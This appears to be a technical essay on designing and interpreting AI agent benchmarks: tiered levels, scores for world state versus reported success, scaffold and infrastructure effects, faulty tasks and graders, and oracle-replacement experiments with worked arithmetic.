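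Images did not improve GPT-4o's scores even on the tasks meant to test vision. Each household environment has a "visual appearance" subset of 50 tasks that identify objects by features such as colour or shape. GPT-4o completed 46% of these with images and 52% without in one environment, and 68% and 74% in the other. The difference of three tasks in each environment is too small to show that images do harm, but it is enough to show that a subset with this name does not necessarily test vision. The model may be able to guess the right object from the list of permitted actions, which names the available objects.

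Yang and colleagues also read 110 of GPT-4o's failed runs. They attributed 4% of the errors in EB-ALFRED to perception, compared with 33% of those with the robot arm. This agrees with the text-only results, which is reassuring because the two methods have different weaknesses. Running a level without the input it supposedly tests takes little effort and would be a sensible check before anyone interprets a low score on a "perception" level.

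### Single skills, then their combinations

The whole tasks in NativeEmbodied use the skills that its probes test, but they weren't built by combining particular probes. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that design with VIGIL, a benchmark of 1,000 episodes in simulated homes. The episodes fall into eight families of 125. Four families each test one skill within 5 to 20 steps: clicking on a visible object, walking up to one, finding one that is out of sight, or reporting a state such as whether a lamp is on. The other four combine skills and allow 25 to 40 steps. In the simplest, the agent walks up to an object and uses it. In the next, it has to find the object first. The third involves moving objects in several stages, and the fourth involves clearing an obstacle.

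This arrangement lets an evaluator compare a combination with its parts. Qwen3.6-27B reached the object in 57% of episodes that required only walking up to it, and achieved the required result in 54% of those that also required using it, so the extra action apparently added little difficulty. It found hidden objects 47% of the time. If finding an object were independent of approaching and using it, the model should have managed all three in about 25% of episodes (0.47 × 0.54), but it managed only 13%. The combination may add a difficulty of its own, such as remembering the goal during a long search, or the objects in the combined episodes may be harder to reach. We can't tell which from the scores, because the combined episodes are not the simpler ones with a step added.

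VIGIL also separates doing a task from knowing that it is done. The agent sees only what is in front of it and gets no confirmation that an action has worked. It has to end each episode with a report, such as "success", "on" or "closed", which a program compares with the true state of the room. There are two scores:

- *W*, for world state, is the percentage of episodes that end with the room in the required state.
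- *B*, for benchmark success, is the percentage in which the room is in the required state and the agent has ended with a report that matches it.

*B* can never exceed *W*. The difference between them is the share of episodes in which the agent achieved the result but got no credit because it reported wrongly or not at all.

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B show why the difference matters. Their *W* scores are 40.4% and 39.9%, meaning the room ended in the required state in 404 and 399 of the 1,000 episodes, so they are practically equal at doing the tasks. But Doubao's *B* is 37.1% and InternVL's is 17.4%, so Doubao lost credit for 33 of its 404 achievements and InternVL for 225 of its 399.

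In 201 of those 225 episodes, InternVL used up its steps without making a report. After reaching the goal, it mostly kept walking around. More than half of the lost episodes came from the two simplest families, clicking on a visible object and walking up to one. InternVL clicked on the right object in 79% of the clicking episodes but got credit in 16%. For Doubao, the figures were 77% and 75%.

A developer who saw only *B* would think that InternVL was half as good as Doubao at household tasks, and might spend months improving its vision or movement. Comparing *W* with *B* suggests that the problem is at the end of the task instead. The comparison doesn't show whether InternVL fails to notice that it has finished, or notices but fails to say so. Changing the instructions might be enough to fix the second fault.

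Another possible explanation is that InternVL gets stuck on furniture and runs out of steps before it can report. To test this, Chen, Fang and colleagues told the agents after each action whether the target was out of reach and whether something had blocked their path, but not whether the task was complete. Doubao's *W* rose by 12.1 points and its *B* by 12.6. InternVL's collisions fell from 11.9 to 7.4 per episode, but its *W* fell by 0.6 points and its *B* rose by only 1.5. Getting stuck therefore explains little of its failure to report.

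An agent that reports badly can still have a small difference between *W* and *B* if it rarely reaches the required state. Claude Sonnet 4 made false reports in 70% of all episodes, but its difference was only 4.1 points because it reached the required state so rarely (25.2%) that it had few successes for a false report to void. The same thing happens to most models in the hardest families. InternVL reached the required state in 5.6% of the episodes with several stages and got credit for 4.8%. This small difference hides its poor reporting, which is obvious in the easy families.

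### The same task with different information

A designer can also keep the task the same and change what the agent is told, as Yang and colleagues did when they removed the images. In *VISTA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026), coding agents build 18 complete applications, ten for the web and eight for Android phones. For the web applications, the agent gets one of three amounts of information: written requirements alone, the requirements and a picture of every page, or both of these and a file that lists the position and arrangement of the components.

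The grader looks for each required component in the finished application and operates it. It gives the component one score between 0 and 1 for being the right thing in the right place and another for working as it should. It multiplies the two, so a perfectly placed button that does nothing scores zero, and then averages the results over the components. This design rules out more alternative explanations than any of the others because the application and the grader stay the same, so a difference in score between two amounts of information can come only from the information or from chance.

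Guo and colleagues tested two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with different amounts of information. The agents' average number of tool calls rose from 53.5 with text alone to 69.3 with pictures and 71.5 with both pictures and the component file, but their scores hardly changed. The estimated effects of adding information or prescribing a programming framework were no larger than 0.023 in either direction, and every 95% confidence interval included zero.

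Transcripts from the wider study of 14 models suggest that agents often don't look at the pictures, which is a simpler explanation than that the models can't use them. In 44.5% of runs, the agent never opened a screenshot, although its instructions told it to study one before writing each page. The figure was 71.1% for runs under OpenAI's Codex scaffold, which GPT-5.5 used, and 21.8% under Claude Code and Cursor. The comparison therefore measures the effect of offering pictures, which can be close to zero even if looking at them would help a great deal. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem because their agents automatically received an image at every planning step.

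The combined score may also miss improvements in layout. When people rated how faithful the finished pages were to the design, their ratings correlated at 0.66 with the placement score but only 0.43 with the combined score. A page can match the design more closely yet gain little in the combined score if its buttons still don't work. Comparing placement scores alone would be a fairer test of whether pictures help with layout.

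The separate scores for placement and behaviour are useful even without a difference between the inputs. On the web applications, with all the information available, 13 of the 14 models scored lower on behaviour than on placement. GPT-6 Astra had the best placement score, 0.756, but scored 0.505 on behaviour and came seventh overall. Scoring a button's placement and behaviour separately is roughly like recording *W* and *B* separately for an episode in VIGIL, since an ordinary pass or fail would combine the two.

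### Levels that only rank difficulty

Many benchmarks have levels that are not meant to identify a skill. GAIA, a 2023 set of questions for general-purpose assistants, has three levels, which depend roughly on how many steps and tools a person needs to find the answer. At any level, one question may require a web search and another a calculation from a spreadsheet. Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on live websites, also sorts its tasks by number of steps. According to Wang, Zhang and colleagues, the 83 easy tasks take a person up to five steps, the 143 medium ones six to ten, and the 74 hard ones eleven or more.

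Such levels help in judging how long a task an agent can be trusted with, and they keep a benchmark useful after agents master the easy part. They help very little in tracing a failure to its cause. An agent that passes most easy tasks and few hard ones might be poor at planning or might forget what it has read. It might also make small mistakes at a constant rate and have more opportunities to make them on the hard ones. To find out which, an evaluator would have to relabel the tasks by the skills they require.

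### A hierarchy inferred from failures

All the designs so far begin with a theory of which tasks need which skills. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, worked in the opposite direction. They gave agents 150 customer-support tasks at Corecraft, a simulated online shop for computer parts, and sorted the failures by type. The best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of the tasks. From the failures of all the models, Ritchie and colleagues inferred five levels of capability:

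1. Tool use means choosing the right tool and filling in its fields correctly. Nova 1 Pro, asked for customers with gold status, entered "gold" as a customer's identification number.
2. Planning means working out the steps in between. Two models had to find buyers of a recalled product and searched the orders by its name, without first looking up the product number that the search required.
3. Adaptability means changing the plan when something goes wrong. Three models searched for the brand "Vortex Labs", which the database spelled as one word, and told the customer that the shop didn't stock it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the empty result suspicious and searched another way.
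4. Groundedness means keeping to the facts of the situation. Kimi K2 Turbo searched for orders from August 2024, although its instructions gave the current date as September 2025 and the task asked for August 2025.
5. Common sense means drawing conclusions that nobody has spelled out. GPT-5 had to pick out the support tickets that were really about returns. It missed a customer who wanted a refund and mentioned that the package had arrived.

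Weaker models failed mostly at the first two levels and stronger ones at the last two. This plausibly describes how agents improve, and a developer could use it to decide what to look for in a transcript. But the levels classify failures rather than tasks. An early mistake with a tool can hide a lack of common sense, so the order of the levels may partly reflect the order in which a task requires each ability.

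Ritchie and colleagues write that the capabilities overlap and develop in parallel, and that even the best models sometimes make elementary mistakes with tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once invented a customer's email address, which is a failure of groundedness. It recovered when the search found nothing, and that required adaptability, a capability from the level below.

The labels also depend on who reads the transcript. One customer asked about graphics cards and added that the name on the account "should be set to Sarah Kim". GPT-5 took this as a request to change the name. Ritchie and colleagues count this as a failure of common sense, because the customer was only identifying herself, but many human support staff might have made the same reading. This kind of hierarchy is a good source of hypotheses, but testing it would require new tasks, such as ones where the tools are trivial to use and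 only the common-sense step is difficult.

The table sets out the main comparison that each design allows.

| Design and example | What is held fixed | What a contrast can show |
|---|---|---|
| Skill tests, then whole tasks (MMBench-GUI) | The model; for the two skill tests, also the stock of screenshots | Whether models that are weak at a skill also fail whole tasks |
| Separate probes beside whole tasks (NativeEmbodied) | The simulator and, for most tasks, the basic movements | Which skills a model lacks and, with help added, which of them limit a whole task |
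| Single skills, then combinations (VIGIL) | The simulator, the controls and the duty to report | Whether a combination is harder than its parts suggest, and whether the agent knows when it has finished |
| Same task, different information (VISTA) | The application and the grader | Whether offering more information improves the result |
| Difficulty only (GAIA) | The general kind of task | How success changes as tasks get longer |
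| Hierarchy inferred from failures (Corecraft) | The 150 tasks and the tools | Which types of mistake are common in weaker and stronger models |

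## What does a drop in score from one level to the next show?

Cumulative levels are meant to support a simple inference: an agent that does well at one level and badly at the next lacks the capability that the next level adds. The inference rests on four premises:

1. The upper level demands everything the lower one demands, plus one new capability.
2. Apart from that capability, the tasks at the two levels are comparable.
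3. A score means the same thing at both levels.
4. The agent passes the lower level.

Even if all four hold, the drop is evidence about the model only if the scaffold, the test machine and the tasks worked properly.

### Eight kinds of agent, four results

In the ideal case, an agent either has or lacks each of three capabilities (perception, interaction and system building), and it passes a level exactly when it has everything the level demands. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of agent, but the benchmark can produce only four results, because an agent that fails one level also fails every level above it.

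| Levels passed | What the result implies | Kinds of agent that fit |
|---|---|---|
| None | No perception; the other two capabilities are unknown | 4 |
| Static pages | Perception but no interaction; system building is unknown | 2 |
| Static pages and frontends | Perception and interaction but no system building | 1 |
| All three | All three capabilities | 1 |

An agent that lacks only perception gets the same result as one that lacks everything. If a developer repairs an agent's perception, it might then pass all three levels or still fail on the frontends, and the original scores don't help to predict which. The problem grows with the number of capabilities, because *n* capabilities allow 2ⁿ kinds of agent but only *n* + 1 results. Five capabilities would mean 32 kinds of agent and six results.

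At best, then, a drop identifies the lowest missing capability. Separate probes like those in NativeEmbodied could tell all eight kinds apart if each probe required only one capability. Such a probe is hard to design for system building, because the agent has to find out what to build, and an agent that misreads pictures would need that information in some other form.

### Following the same items from level to level

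Real agents pass some items at a level and fail others. An evaluator can therefore ask how often an agent passes the upper level on items where it passed the lower one:

conditional success rate = items passed at both levels ÷ items passed at the lower level

Suppose 100 websites each appear once as a single page and once as a frontend. One agent copies 60 pages and builds 30 frontends, while another copies 90 pages and builds 45 frontends. Each agent builds frontends only for sites whose pages it also copied, so the conditional rate, the share of copied sites for which it also builds the frontend, is 50% for both. If the premises hold, the two are equally good at what frontends add, and the second agent's higher frontend score comes from reading the pictures better.

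This works only if the same websites appear at both levels. Otherwise, an evaluator can only divide one score by the other. For the first agent that gives 30/60, or 50%, but this is right only if the agent also reads 60% of the frontends' designs correctly. The true rate is 33% if those designs are plainer and it reads 90% of them correctly, or 75% if they are busier and it reads only 40%. Vision2Web's published scores are averages with no matching between levels, so they allow only this division.

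Even with matching, a weak agent's conditional rate is probably measured on easier websites than a strong agent's, because the items that a weak agent passes at the lower level tend to be the easy ones. Comparing two agents only on items that both passed at the lower level reduces this problem but leaves a smaller sample.

*CORE-Bench* (2024), which tests whether agents can reproduce published research from the original code and data, does repeat its items across levels. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains that its 45 tasks ask the same questions at all three levels but give the agent less information at each harder level. The easiest level is about interpreting results, according to the leaderboard page *CORE-Bench Hard*. At the hardest, the agent gets the code, the data and a README file, and has to get everything running by itself. An agent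 that answers a question at the easiest level but misses it at the hardest can evidently interpret the result, so it probably had trouble installing or running the software. This inference is much safer than any an evaluator could draw from Vision2Web's averages.

Comparing scores between levels can still mislead. The benchmark's maintainers reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that one task required a dataset from a web address that no longer worked. An agent could interpret the paper's results at the easiest level but could not reproduce them at the hardest, and this would look like a lack of skill at running code. It was more common for a task to be too easy. Nadgir and colleagues found 20 tasks at the hardest level with shortcuts, such as an answer already in one of the supplied files. An agent could pass these without running anything, so they did not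 require the skill that the level was supposed to add.

An early failure also doesn't always prevent a later success. The data company Snorkel AI publishes results for 36 programming problems with 196 checkpoints, each of which extends the agent's own earlier code. GPT-6 Astra, at a very high effort setting, passed all of a checkpoint's own tests 31.6% of the time, but only 16.3% under strict scoring, which also counts earlier checkpoints. At about 30 checkpoints, the agent got everything new right even though something from an earlier checkpoint was wrong, so not every checkpoint needs everything before it.

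### Testing the premises on Vision2Web

Average scores don't always fall from one level to the next, although He et al. write that performance falls consistently as the levels rise. In four of the sixteen pairings of model and scaffold, the average rises from static pages to frontends. Under OpenHands, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 averages 53.4 on static pages and 56.6 on frontends.

This is because the average includes only visual scores on static pages, but is the mean of a visual and a functional score on frontends. Claude Opus 4.5's visual score falls from 53.4 to 46.5, but its functional score of 66.7 raises the average. On visual scores alone, 14 of the 16 pairings get worse, one stays at zero and one improves.

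Even the visual scores are not fully comparable, because the static average includes tablet and phone layouts, which are harder. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 58.9 on desktop pages alone. If the frontends' pictures show desktop pages, which seems likely, its visual score fell by 12.4 points, not 6.9.

The one pairing that improves is Seed-1.8-VL, a model from ByteDance, under OpenHands. Its average rises from 1.3 on static pages to 20.2 on multi-page frontends, where it passes a third of the functional tests. The model can evidently copy a page, because under Claude Code it scored 18.0 on static pages even though only 43% of them started. If pages that didn't start count as zero, the ones that did averaged about 42, close to GPT-5's 44. Under OpenHands 72% of its static pages started, but they averaged less than 2, so something other than copying ability must have ruined them. They may have been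 blank, for example.

Failed starts also lower visual scores at the upper levels, because a judge can't see a site that isn't running. Under OpenHands, all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's static pages started, and its visual score was 47.1. On full-stack sites it scored 15.7, but a third never started, and the rest averaged about 23.5. Roughly a quarter of the drop in visual score therefore comes from sites that didn't start, and that part doesn't measure how well the model sees.

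The tasks at different levels are more alike in subject than in size. Content sites such as news pages and forums make up 40% of static tasks, 45% of frontends and 37% of full-stack sites, and business tools make up 17%, 17% and 19%. This mix changes too little to explain the large drops in score. Size is a bigger concern, but how much it matters depends on the scoring. Frontends have an average of 7.5 tests, and full-stack sites have 28.2. Suppose each test checks one requirement, an agent gets each requirement right 98% of the time, and a task passes only if every requirement is right. The agent would complete 86% of tasks with 7.5 requirements and 57% of tasks with 28.2, a drop of 29 points even though it isn't missing any capability. Vision2Web largely avoids this problem by scoring the share of tests that pass, as long as the tests don't depend on one another.

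Vision2Web has no pass mark, so an evaluator can't tell whether agents pass the lower level. The best average on static pages is 55.8 out of 100. The judge is strict, so this may well be good enough to build on, but the evaluator still can't rule out perception as the cause of a later drop. A very low score on the lower level also limits how large the drop can be. Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 11.9 to zero under Claude Code, a much smaller drop than Gemini 3 Pro's, but only because it started so low.

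A drop may also be partly due to chance. Under OpenHands, 21 of Gemini 3 Pro's 27 full-stack sites started, or 77.8%. The standard error is √(0.778 × 0.222 / 27), or about 8 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 62% to 93%. The functional score covers about 760 tests, but tests on the same site tend to pass or fail together, so the evidence is closer to 27 independent observations than to 760.

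Scores can also change when an agent repeats the same tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified's 500 software-repair tasks. Scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points from one run of the benchmark to another. Variation in both scores affects the difference between two levels, and most levels have far fewer than 500 tasks, which usually makes their scores vary more.

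### The same model in another scaffold

A drop in score can change when the scaffold does, which is the clearest sign that the drop need not come from the model. These are Vision2Web's averages for three models under both scaffolds.

| Model | Scaffold | Static pages | Frontends | Full-stack sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Code | 52.3 | 14.0 | 9.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | OpenHands | 55.8 | 35.2 | 17.2 |
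| GPT-5 | Claude Code | 43.1 | 44.0 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5 | OpenHands | 44.7 | 43.2 | 34.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 50.5 | 54.9 | 43.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | OpenHands | 53.4 | 56.6 | 48.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro's score drops 38 points from static pages to frontends under Claude Code and 21 under OpenHands, so changing the scaffold removes nearly half of the larger drop. Failed starts explain only part of the difference. Under Claude Code, 65% of the model's frontends started, compared with 94% under OpenHands, but those that started also scored lower, averaging about 21 compared with 37.

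For GPT-5, the diagnosis depends on the scaffold. Its score drops 27.5 points from frontends to full-stack sites under Claude Code, which looks like a serious weakness in system building, but only 9 points under OpenHands. At the two lower levels, its scores under the two scaffolds are within two points of each other, so testing only easy tasks would not have revealed this difference.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied how far such results carry over to other scaffolds. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the agents or models being ranked. Across nine benchmarks, it ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for combinations of a model and a scaffold, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for models alone. A leaderboard that ranks complete agents well can therefore still rank the models inside them poorly.

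Adding tasks doesn't solve this. For models, the formula is

reliability = σ²(M) ÷ [σ²(M) + σ²(MT)/*t* + σ²(MS)/*s* + σ²(E)/(*t* × *s*)]

where *t* is the number of tasks and *s* the number of scaffolds. σ²(M) is the variance from lasting differences between models, σ²(MT) from models doing better on some tasks than others, σ²(MS) from models suiting some scaffolds better than others, and σ²(E) from everything else. As *t* grows, two of the unwanted terms shrink towards zero, but σ²(MS)/*s* stays the same. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of these benchmarks by less than 0.1. For Online-Mind2Web it would go from 0.148 to 0.153. More tasks at each level would likewise measure a drop more precisely, but only for the scaffold in use.

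They also estimate an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more between scaffolds than between models. A new scaffold could then gain successes at one level and lose as many at another, which would change the scores for those levels but not the total.

There is good evidence that the model matters more than the scaffold on average. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, each under two scaffolds. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, they found a gap of 0.451 between the best and worst models on a scale from 0 to 1, about five times the gap between scaffolds (0.087). But the models ranged from the very small GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, so a wide gap between them is unsurprising.

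Developers usually choose between models that are closer in ability, and there the scaffold can matter more than the model. In *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, moving the model HY4 to another scaffold raised its score by 11.0 points, while two changes of model within a scaffold raised the score by 5.1 and 6.0. Averages also hide large effects on particular models. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks, CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% under a simple command-line scaffold and 54.7% under OpenAI's Codex. The much smaller GPT-5.4 nano went from 37.4% to 52.1%, which narrowed the gap between the two models from 13.1 points to 2.6.

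The scaffold also affects the type of failure. Nadgir and colleagues classified 56 failures on the corrected version of CORE-Bench's hardest level. Two of the scaffolds, OpenCode and CORE-Agent, ran the same three models, though with somewhat different reasoning settings. Of OpenCode's 20 failures, eight were timeouts after repeated unsuccessful repairs and six came from missing or incompatible software packages. CORE-Agent had 26 failures. None came from package problems, and in 14 the agent computed the wrong quantity. An evaluator who saw only one scaffold's runs might conclude that these models can't set up software, if the scaffold was OpenCode, or that they misunderstand the questions, if it was CORE-Agent.

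Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks with CORE-Agent, so CORE-Agent is not simply a bad scaffold. GPT-5.4 accounts for 19 of CORE-Agent's 26 failures, having solved 51% of the tasks with it and 95% with Codex.

### Live websites and limited memory

Sometimes the agent can't reach what it needs. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate this problem from the effect of the scaffold. They ran seven existing benchmarks under one shared scaffold but kept each benchmark's own tasks and rules for success. For two sets of web-research tasks, they also replaced the live web with saved copies of the relevant pages. Comparing the first two columns of scores below shows the effect of changing the scaffold, and comparing the last two shows the effect of changing the environment.

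| Tasks and model | Original scaffold | Shared scaffold, live web | Shared scaffold, saved pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL web search, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22.5 | 24.5 | 59.0 |
| BFCL web search, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0 | 71.0 | 78.5 |
| MultiAgentBench research, Llama 3.1 70B | 80.8 | 26.3 | 33.3 |
| MultiAgentBench research, GPT-4o mini | 84.1 | 30.6 | 68.3 |

Llama 3.1 70B lost 54 points when only the scaffold changed, and Qwen3-30B-A3B gained 34 when saved pages replaced the live web. Both models are old, but these effects are too large to ignore. On the live web, some reference pages had disappeared, some sites blocked automated visitors, and advertisements and menus filled the model's context window. A low final score could result from any of these problems or from poor research.

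Zhu and colleagues warn that the gaps are not causal estimates of how much an unstable web lowers scores. The saved pages come from the benchmarks' own lists of sources and are cleaner than live ones. Qwen3-30B-A3B took in about 127,000 tokens per task on the live web and only 17,000 from saved pages, so with saved pages it avoided a lot of searching and reading as well as dead links. Still, the results are a good reason to interpret a drop in score cautiously when the lower level uses fixed files and the upper one uses the live web.

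The test machine can have a similar effect. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same Claude model attempted the same command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings for memory and processing power. Infrastructure errors caused 5.8% of tasks to fail with the strictest limits and 0.5% with no limits. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones.

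Fewer crashes explain only part of this gain. Up to about three times the recommended resources, crashes became rarer but the success rate hardly changed, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, success rose faster than crashes fell, because agents could use methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models install several large software packages and run out of memory before writing any of the solution, while others write the mathematics from scratch and need very little memory. A strict memory limit therefore makes some models look worse at statistics when they differ mainly in how they usually approach the task.

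Memory limits lower scores more on demanding tasks. On SWE-bench, where tasks use less memory, Anthropic found that five times the memory raised the score by only 1.5 points. A static web page needs hardly any memory, whereas a full-stack site may need a server, a database and a browser running at once. A memory limit that never affects the lowest level could therefore lower the score at the highest, even if the model has no weakness there.

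Time and step limits cause a similar problem, because long tasks reach them and short ones rarely do. Zhu and colleagues attribute 32.4% of GPT-5 mini's failures to the step limit. They think the model is poor at knowing when to stop, which is plausible, but a higher limit would show how many of those runs were about to succeed. Terminal-Bench's maintainers took this approach in version 4.0, setting the limit at eight hours for every task. Leading models now rarely or never reach it.

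### Broken tasks and wrong grades

Recent audits have found many faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, and some instructions mislead the agent. Other tests accept incomplete solutions. Agents can therefore still pass some broken tasks, which explains how the best models could reach 80.3% on this benchmark.

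The tasks that agents fail seem more likely to be faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often got wrong and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. Shi, Lin and colleagues reviewed the hardest tasks from more than 30 benchmarks and rejected about a third as broken. In four of the rejected tasks, the agent had to respond to simulated events that never happened, so every attempt timed out.

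Broken tasks, which are impossible to complete, matter most when designers choose the top level based on which tasks agents fail, because broken tasks easily pass that filter. Suppose 5% of tasks at the lower level and 30% at the upper level are broken, and an agent completes 90% of the sound tasks at both. It will score 85.5% at the lower level and 63% at the upper, a drop of 22.5 points that doesn't reflect any missing capability.

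Repairing faulty tasks can remove part of a gap in scores. Terminal-Bench (2026) describes corrections to 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. One task's instructions specified a query in one database language, but its tests required another. Nine tasks no longer worked properly because an online resource they needed had changed, and eight allowed too little memory or time for at least one valid solution. After the corrections, the score of Claude Opus 4.6 under Claude Code rose by 12.1%, and no task remained that every agent failed.

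Scores can also differ between levels because the grader makes more mistakes at one level than at the other. If an agent truly passes 80% of tests at both levels, but the grader gives the wrong verdict on 5% of tests at the lower level and 20% at the upper, the agent scores 77% at the lower level and 68% at the upper. He and colleagues report an overall error rate for their functional grader, but not one for each level. The full-stack tests involve longer sequences of actions, so a higher error rate there would not be surprising.

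Some grading mistakes only become noticeable once agents are good. When the top score at the original CORE-Bench's hardest level was around 20%, hardly anyone would have noticed a rule that rejected valid answers. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95%, an increase that Anthropic's guide also describes. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a new scaffold raised the score to 78%, and corrections to nine tasks added the other 17 points. It is therefore worth checking a strong agent's remaining failures by hand before attributing them to the model.

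### Easy tasks that agents fail

Comparing levels also means assuming that tasks people consider harder are harder for the agent. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) cites several studies in which language models solved challenging problems but failed simpler ones. Its own experiments show that people's difficulty ratings are easy to recover from the models' internal activity. The models apparently represent what people find difficult, but this doesn't ensure that they get the easy problems right.

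Agents show the same inconsistency. Zhu and colleagues used a shared scaffold to test two models on single-turn requests and on long customer-service tasks for a telephone company. GPT-5 mini succeeded on 54.8% of one set of single-turn requests and 79.9% of the telephone tasks, which took it 33 steps on average. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 83.1% to 35.1%. The two sets have different rules for success, so the size of each change means little, but different rules don't easily explain why the models moved in opposite directions. A benchmark that used these two sets as levels would show a severe drop for one model and a large improvement for the other.

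One possible explanation is that GPT-5 mini takes too many steps. It averaged 4.3 steps on the single-turn requests, compared with 2.8 for Gemini 3 Flash. Checking further might help in a long conversation but spoil a task that needs one correct call.

Strong agents also make elementary mistakes, which can happen at any level. Shi, Lin and colleagues found that most failures by leading models on hard tasks involved wrong facts or faulty algorithms, but every agent occasionally made a syntax error or failed to submit a required file.

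Over many tasks, the usual order of difficulty is fairly reliable. In the same study, a single general factor explained most of the differences in scores across the 54 benchmarks, so a model that did well on one usually did well on the others. Results on individual tasks are less predictable. In *DeltaScience*, task difficulty explained 52.3% of the variation in scores and the choice of agent 15.9%. The remaining 31.8% was a mixture of chance and agents being unusually good or bad at particular tasks. An evaluator can therefore put some trust in a large drop across many tasks, but much less in one failure on an easy task or one success on a hard one. Running the lower levels is also useful when an agent does well at the top, because it may still fail easier tasks.

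## What does replacing one component with a perfect one reveal?

Oracle replacement compares an agent's usual run with one in which a single component's output is corrected. The tasks and the rest of the agent stay the same, which avoids the main problem with comparing levels. The replacement might be a true list of the objects in a room, a plan that works, a robot arm that never slips, or an accurate report of whether the last action succeeded.

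The experiment requires an agent with separable parts and a source of right answers. In a simulated home, the simulator can supply the answers because it has a record of every object. For photographs or real websites, people usually have to supply them.

### Repairing an image captioner by hand

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, used people as the oracle. They studied a system that writes captions for photographs. It isn't an agent, but it has three learned components in a row, and the problems they found also occur in agents:

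- The visual detector lists words for the things and activities in the picture, with a confidence score for each. It can use only 1,000 words.
- The language model turns these words into 500 likely captions, without access to the picture.
- The reranker compares the captions with the picture and picks one.

One photograph got the caption "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although it didn't show a blender. The detector had listed one with a fairly low score of 0.57. The language model then produced an odd sentence, and the reranker chose it despite the low score. Nushi and colleagues call such components entangled, because all three contributed to the mistake and nobody can say how much of it each one caused.

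The researchers measured how much fixing each component would improve the captions. For 1,000 photographs, paid workers corrected the detector's list of words, deleted captions that were ungrammatical or made no sense, or chose the best of the reranker's top ten. The researchers put each correction back into the system, ran the later components as usual, and had workers rate the final captions.

| Component repaired | Satisfactory captions (%) | Gain (points) |
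|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | – |
| Visual detector | 68.0 | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3 | 1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6 | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9 | 29.1 |

The system's designers had expected the detector to matter most, but repairing the reranker helped more, partly because the reranker comes last, so workers who repaired it were choosing the final caption themselves. Repairing the language model helped only a little, but workers could only delete its bad captions and could not write better ones. For 19.2% of the photographs, most workers found no suitable caption among the ten. The small gain therefore shows that deleting captions achieves little, and a language model that could describe unusual scenes might still help a lot.

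Some repairs made the output worse. For a picture of a teddy bear in glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer, and the caption put the bear on a computer. When workers removed the computer from the list, the new caption described a person in glasses holding the bear, because the language model assigned a low probability to a bear wearing glasses. Correcting only the activities on the detector's lists lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. That drop could be chance, but some captions were clearly bad, such as "A woman holding an office".

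Ordinary software rarely behaves like this. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) compares the captioner with a program that computes taxes. If the deductions are wrong, a programmer can check whether that part of the program handled the income figure it received correctly. If it did, the fault lies earlier. Fixing one part may expose a bug in another, but it should never make a correct tax return wrong. For the captioner, no rule defines the correct list of words for a photograph or the correct caption for a list. A learned component may also have adapted to the usual mistakes of the one before it, in which case a perfect input would differ from what it was trained on.

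### Two components, four runs

Suppose an agent perceives its task correctly 50% of the time and plans correctly 40% of the time. If the two are independent and the agent must do both to complete a task, it completes 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of its tasks. An experimenter can replace either component, or both, with a perfect one.

| | Agent's own planning | Perfect planning |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own perception | 20% | 50% |
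| Perfect perception | 40% | 100% |

Perfect perception adds 20 points and perfect planning adds 30, but together they add 80. The difference between the joint gain and the sum of the separate gains is the interaction:

interaction = 80 − 20 − 30 = 30 points

These 30 points come from tasks where both perception and planning fail (0.5 × 0.6 = 30%). Such a task still fails if only one of them is repaired, so neither separate experiment counts it.

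So there is no single correct answer to how much of the failure is due to perception. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages a component's contribution over every possible order of repairs. Perfect perception adds 20 points if it comes first and 50 if planning is already perfect, so its share is (20 + 50)/2 = 35. Planning's share is (30 + 60)/2 = 45. The shares add up to 80 because each component gets its separate gain plus half of the interaction. This even split is a convention, however, and it can mislead a developer who can afford only one repair, because perfecting perception alone will gain 20 points rather than 35.

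An interaction in percentage points also doesn't mean that the components influence each other. In this example they are independent by assumption. Perfect perception doubles the success rate, perfect planning multiplies it by 2.5, and together they multiply it by 2 × 2.5 = 5, so the effects don't interact when measured as ratios.

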